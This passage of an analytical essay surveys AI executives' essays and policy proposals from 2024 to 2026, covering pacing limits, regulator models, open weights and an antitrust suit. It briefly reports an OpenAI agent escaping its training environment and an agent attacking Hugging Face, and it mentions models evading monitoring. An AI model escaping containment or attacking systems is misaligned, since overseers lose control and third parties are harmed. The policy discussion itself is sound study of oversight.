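Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" is harder to judge. His later estimates put it further off, so by his own reckoning the earliest date had probably slipped. But 2026 was only the near end of a range, so a year without powerful AI doesn't refute the forecast. The estimate he made in January 2026 is a better test because it runs out in January 2028. Readers can then check his detailed definition item by item.

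### Barkett's comparison

In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, argues that Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* are built the same way, though the two men sound very different. Barkett compared the essays, both from autumn 2024, using critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording and omissions portray the world and who has authority in it. Barkett borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who used it for shared visions of a desirable future that technology will bring about and that institutions, usually states, promote. Barkett worries that AI companies now produce such visions without answering to voters.

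Much of the argument rests on the opening of *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI. He thought he could achieve more by focusing on the risks, he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, he disliked leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he wanted to avoid the baggage of science fiction. Barkett thinks Amodei then does much of what he said he wanted to avoid, and finds four such moves in both essays.

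| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: disowning the role of prophet while playing it | Concedes that it won't be "an entirely positive story", then turns at once to the upside | Objects to prophetic talk, then predicts the end of most diseases |
| Teleological naturalization: presenting AI as the next step in history | The path is "paved with compute, energy, and human will" | AI speeds up a journey to "where humanity was already headed" |
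| Qualified acknowledgment: admitting problems without letting them dent the optimism | Jobs will change, but a lamplighter would marvel at today's prosperity | Intelligence has five limits, but biology still goes ten times faster |
| Implicit indispensability: making the company seem necessary without showing it as a business | "We" slides between humanity and OpenAI | Anthropic appears only twice, and its competitors never |

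Barkett concludes that Altman writes as a prophet and Amodei as a scientist, but that their writing has an identical underlying structure. Rival companies have good reasons to sound different, so if their leaders' essays still share a structure, the cause must lie at least partly in the companies' shared position, not just in the two men or their publicity plans.

Barkett concludes a lot from two texts, and no second person classified the passages independently. The moves are also broad enough that many hopeful essays about a technology would contain them. The argument needs the two authors to be more independent than they were, since they had worked together at OpenAI and Amodei published a few weeks after Altman. Barkett acknowledges that imitation may explain part of the similarity and that there is no comparable company to test the theory on, and makes no claim about whether readers were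 persuaded. The introduction also dates both essays a month late, to October and November 2024, although the section on data gives the correct dates.

A simpler explanation of Amodei's disclaimers is that they are a careful writer's ordinary hedging before a strong claim. Barkett rejects this, arguing that real hedging narrows the claims that follow and Amodei's doesn't. By that test, some of Amodei's hedging is real. He leaves out uploaded minds and space exploration, in keeping with his complaint about science fiction, and elsewhere he refuses to predict a century of progress in a single year. He also saw no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, which is hard to reconcile with Barkett's claim that he presents democracy's victory as permanent. His disclaimer about propaganda, however, narrows nothing, and readers have as much reason to remember Anthropic's commercial interest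 after it as before.

Amodei's 2026 essays fit the theory only in part. Risk is now their main subject rather than a passing mention. He names OpenAI, discusses Anthropic's tests and failures at length, and lists AI companies among the possible threats. By September he was arguing for a slower pace, one of the alternatives that Barkett says such essays leave out. But he still called the arrival of AI "inevitable" in January, and he still began by separating himself from people who discuss it in the wrong tone. He therefore still makes two of the four moves, which suggests that the other two had more to do with the optimistic purpose of the 2024 essays than with the companies' position.

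### Where Altman puts policy

Altman makes most of his policy proposals away from the blog. In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, he described how governments and companies could ensure that "democratic AI" beats the authoritarian kind (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, Fortune). In the Financial Times, he has also set out a model for regulating AI.

When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, Altman replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) reproduced the reply on his blog in *Pacing the frontier*. Altman matched the central commitment of a long essay in a few lines, without saying who the evaluators would be or what they could publish.

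Three weeks later Altman seemed to be on the other side. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) presented him as pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development. He argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacking because the benefits are much greater. That is compatible with pacing, because someone can accept more fraud from today's models and still want to delay much stronger ones, but Altman didn't explain this. The next day, in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argued in The New Republic that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of how to regulate their companies. She has a point about his moods, but his promise on evaluators concerned what OpenAI would do, and people should hold him to it.

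Altman's more considered statements have appeared on OpenAI's website. In April he published *Our principles* there under his name alone, warning that a small group could end up holding the power that AI brings (Altman, 2026). TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* compared the text with his older blog posts and found that AGI, once the whole point of the company, now came up only in passing. In June he and Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a "third phase" for the company, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

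### A speed limit, and Anthropic's answer

The most important of these texts, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, came out on 30 November 2026. Its listed authors are Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI itself. Listing OpenAI as an author makes the proposal a company position, whereas readers of Amodei's essays have to guess whether he is speaking for his company.

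Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

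The week before, Pachocki had called for industry-wide limits and suggested basing them on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of eight is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors. He linked to Amodei's September essay when explaining the need for shared safety measures, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

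Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for Anthropic on its research pages on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to collaborate. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site Ifeng summarised in *Anthropic responds to the AI speed-limit idea* (2026).

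The first is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He wants companies to also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

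The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is hard to dismiss, even though the scores are Anthropic's own. Pachocki had already admitted that his measure leaves out advances made after pretraining. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who had been unimpressed by Anthropic's six-week delay, reached a similar view two days before Kaplan. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought that perplexity limits would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing. They too worried about gaming, since a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z.

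Both proposals are incomplete. Altman and Brockman chose a measure but no threshold, and Amodei gave a waiting period in days but did not specify the capability levels at which companies should hold models back. Even so, the exchange led two competitors to publish figures that such companies normally keep secret. Amodei started the exchange on his personal site, and it became precise only after the chief scientists took it up on the companies' sites.

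### OpenAI's staff blog

OpenAI has had another blog, *Intelligence Age*, since August 2026. It belongs to the Strategic Futures team, which studies how a free society could keep individual rights once AI can do most work. In the opening post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation could end that need. People might then still vote as usual but lose their real influence.

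The opening post, by Dean Ball, has a notice above the argument that it gives its author's views and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees, and that the same will generally hold for later posts. Neither "Three Observations" nor Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has a similar notice. Ball can sensibly separate his views from OpenAI's because readers have no reason to think he can commit the company to anything. Altman and Amodei, as chief executives, can commit their companies and have done so in posts under their own names, so the same notice would be much less believable from either of them.

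## Essays by other executives, and what the genre achieves

In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to release its next model only to government-vetted partners. Officials and companies were improvising, and that summer several other chief executives published ideas about what the rules should be.

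Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, went first with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of about 1,300 words published on X and Substack on 14 July. He asks the United States to set up a standards body to test the most capable models before release. AI companies would pay most of the cost, and independent experts and people from the open-source community would sit on the board. The body would classify models as "frontier" based on their benchmark scores, regardless of where they were made or whether anyone can download them.

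At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body would eventually write tests the companies had never seen, because a company can tune a model to a test it knows. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation looked serious enough.

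On 24 July, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). It is a joint letter, though journalists often count it among the manifestos. It is about 970 words long and lists 25 organisations at the end, but no individuals. The signatories ask for computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They also want distillation to stay legal. Three days before Huang's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that steal American intellectual property, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026). Axios reported that Huang had also rallied Google and OpenAI to sign, but neither is on Nvidia's list.

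Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written at greater length each year. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a 622-word letter from July 2025 signed "Mark", he promises everyone a superintelligent assistant and asks governments for nothing. On 28 July 2026 he published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August by a 6,500-word essay on Meta's website, *The Future is for Everyone*. He had already used the essay's title as a slogan in July to launch a Meta advertising campaign, as Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported.

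In the August essay, Zuckerberg asks for faster construction of datacenters and power plants, continued controls on chip exports, looser restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation. He accepts that taking longer to deal with new risks may be safer when American labs are well ahead, but he opposes a fixed review timetable for every release because he thinks even a month's delay could sometimes end the country's lead. He proposes instead that labs give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that its engineers can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems early.

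He also promises that Meta will release open models again, although in 2025 he had stressed being "careful about what we choose to open source". He says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. This is more of a commitment than most of these essays contain, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", so he can remove directors who oppose him.

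Microsoft's leaders mostly supported other people's texts that summer. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, both endorsed the standards body. Ten days later Nadella endorsed the open-weights letter, and the company posted it on its site as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The two endorsements are compatible but in some tension, since Hassabis's tests would eventually be mandatory for open models too.

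### Three regulators to copy

Axios summed up the proposals from Amodei, Hassabis and Altman as an FAA, a FINRA and an IAEA for AI. The FAA is a government agency. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, funded by the brokers and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

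Altman's plan is the hardest to define. In February he told a summit in India that the world might need "something like an IAEA". When he wrote about it in the Financial Times on 1 July, he also cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

| | Amodei (aviation) | Hassabis (brokerage) | Altman (nuclear inspection) |
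|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government, using tests by an agency or by private testers it authorises | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum of governments and experts |
| Is review compulsory? | Yes, above a threshold of computing power | Not at first, but later for the US market | Only for those who want access to the technology |
| Who can block a release | The government, from the start | Nobody at first; later, failing the tests keeps a model out of the US | Nobody directly, though the forum could withhold access |

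Amodei and Hassabis are closer than the labels suggest. Both would let private experts do the testing, but they differ on who has final authority and when the tests become compulsory. Hassabis doesn't say who would judge that the tests were good enough to be made compulsory, or by when. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

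FINRA's own record is a weak argument for self-regulation. Kahn quotes a former head of enforcement there who thinks its fines are so low that some big brokerages would rather pay them than comply. He also cites SLCG, a consulting firm that examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". FINRA applied the label to nobody in the first year, though SLCG found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, draws the same lesson from financial history and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role.

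A different problem with giving an agency a veto is that the president could use it to block models for reasons unrelated to safety. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Amodei asks for protections against political favouritism, but it is hard to see how they would hold if the president can fire the officials who apply them. Hassabis's plan has the same problem, because the SEC is one of those agencies. Gadinis would prefer independent experts to write the standards and outside auditors to check them, as in accounting. Government bodies could veto appointments to the board but would have no other power.

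Inspection would be difficult under Altman's model. An inspector can walk around an enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a datacenter. Amodei has not ruled out something closer to nuclear controls. He wrote in June that the most powerful systems might one day look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", though he didn't want to regulate for that yet.

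### Spreading powerful AI or containing it

Any regulator needs a view on whether wide access to powerful AI is a danger or a protection. Zuckerberg thinks it is a protection. He argues that courts would become less fair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and AI itself, where many systems with different owners would keep one another in check. He said in Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* that centralisation worries him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

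The companies behind the open-weights letter argue more narrowly that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as good. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They admit that a company can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

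In his July post, Amodei opposed a general ban on open models but wanted to keep dangerous capabilities behind tests. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that within 18 months open models might have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. He added that the labs' own closed models would be a danger too. Altman has tried to accommodate both sides of the debate. OpenAI supports investment in open AI while selling closed models, and he wants the government to have an emergency brake.

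The attack on Hugging Face that so alarmed Amodei also strongly supports Zuckerberg's argument, at least for cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can patch it. An OpenAI agent carried out the attack from inside the company, so keeping the model closed had not contained it. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to defend itself because the safeguards on American models hindered that work.

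Biology is different because nobody can quickly protect several billion people. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and that society should adjust if harmful examples start to appear. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that he never explains how this would work for a harm that leaves no chance to adjust, such as an engineered pandemic. That objection seems the right test of his plan, since waiting until something goes wrong works only if people survive the first mistake.

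Zuckerberg also weakens his argument in a passage on recursive self-improvement. He concedes that a system running on a fraction of the world's computing power might make itself so efficient that it outmatched everyone else combined. Giving everybody a good assistant would not prevent that. His solution is for companies that share his aims to build enough computing power to stay competitive, while reserving most of it for people's own goals. That plan depends on Meta and its allies winning a race. Still, the concentration of power that he and Amodei both fear is a real danger, and it might be as hard to reverse as the release of a model.

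### Sales pitch, capture or a closed loop?

Platformer's columnist thinks Zuckerberg's proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests", and they mostly do. Faster permits would help Meta build datacenters, and protecting distillation would help it learn from stronger rivals. Zuckerberg presents Meta's datacenter in Richland Parish, Louisiana, as a model of partnership with a community, but Platformer cites New York Times reporting that the deal involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and that there was no public meeting before officials announced it.

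An author's stake in a proposal is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is wrong. The proposals also don't always match their authors' interests. Zuckerberg, for example, opposes restricting foreign open models, the ones that compete most directly with Meta's.

Fast Company Middle East's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?* makes a cleverer version of the complaint. It argues that people don't write manifestos about the sunrise, so executives who call advanced AI inevitable must suspect that it isn't. AI will not disappear, but the speed and size of the build-out depend on customers, investors and permits, which the essays exist to win. The argument is persuasive about the financial motive but less fair to Hassabis, who writes that "the future is not yet written". Someone can also consistently believe that powerful AI is coming and argue about how to handle it.

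The charge of regulatory capture applies mainly to executives who ask for rules. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, unlike startups, already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process. When Amodei called for binding rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. He replied in July that Anthropic had never wanted a ban on open-weight models. The company's June proposal also exempts small developers.

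That answer works well for small companies but less well for one that grows into a serious rival. Hassabis would exempt startups only while their models stay below the frontier, so a small team that built a very capable model cheaply would have to take the tests. This rule is better for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on who makes it, but it would also suit established companies better. Safety and competition conflict here, and neither man says how much of one he would give up for the other.

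Wahba (2026), in *Tech CEOs are writing 6,500-word manifestos. Who's actually reading?*, makes the bluntest criticism. He thinks the executives are writing for one another, in "a closed loop of founders, investors and the reporters who cover them". He contrasts them with the investor Warren Buffett, who drafted his letters to shareholders as if explaining the business to his sisters. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, also doubts that the essays reach the public, in a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Are Big Tech CEOs Writing Long Manifestos About AI?*

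Wahba gives no readership figures, so his claim about the audience is only a plausible guess. He also calls *Machines of Loving Grace* the longest piece in the genre, which suggests that he had missed *The Adolescence of Technology*. The economics blogger Noah Smith gave the BBC a kinder explanation for the essays, saying the authors think the moment is so important that they must try to influence it.

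Essays that executives write for one another can still be useful. If the aim is to get competitors to accept outside testing or a slower pace, competitors are the right readers. An essay also gives everyone a dated text to quote when its author acts differently from what it says. Anyone can now ask, for example, whether Meta's directors ever turned down a release.

### Evidence of influence

Hassabis's essay looks at first like the genre's great success. Within a week Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, saw merit in it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried on 20 July, described a very similar plan that Bessent had helped develop and that had already reached the White House chief of staff.

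Six days is too short for the essay to have caused the Treasury's plan. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of other labs before he published anything, and some of the plan may have come from those conversations. Bloomberg also noted that the plan fitted an earlier order by Trump for voluntary reviews, so officials might have reached it without Hassabis. The essay probably helped by getting rivals to support the idea in public, which makes a plan easier for a government to adopt.

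Hassabis had hoped to see his proposed body at work before the end of the year, but the idea then lost momentum. In August the White House was creating a checkpoint, possibly voluntary, for the most powerful models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026). By mid-September the Treasury's plan was one of several competing in Washington, and Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In early October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that development should be safe, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

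Employees also influence the chief executives. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down if it began to escape human control. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about six weeks later. The petition used the phrase before he did, though the summer's security incidents may have influenced him more.

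Gadinis thinks companies' practices influence lawmakers more than their proposals do. He argues that the European Union's AI Act copied, almost intact, the review procedures AI companies had already built for themselves. If so, Anthropic's arrangement with METR may shape future law more than the essay that announced it. The essays have most clearly influenced other companies, as when Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators.

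### The antitrust lawsuit

That kind of effect carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

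American competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back what they sell, though each may decide separately to do so. Companies seldom write such agreements down, so plaintiffs have to infer them from behaviour and from what executives tell one another. Amodei proposed in public that companies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and Altman replied, also in public, that he agreed about pacing the frontier, which a plaintiff's lawyer could read as an offer and an acceptance.

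The essays are weak evidence of a deal. Altman accepted an aim and promised to let in evaluators, but he didn't name a limit, date or model. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, which suggests he thought the agreement he wanted had not yet been reached. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so the parts of the essays addressed to Congress carry the least legal risk. The riskiest parts invite rivals to slow down together without a law. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is easier to defend because it didn't depend on anyone else doing the same.

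The subscribers' claim is so far only an allegation. The legal uncertainty extends beyond their case. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but wanted regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation on safety the law allows.
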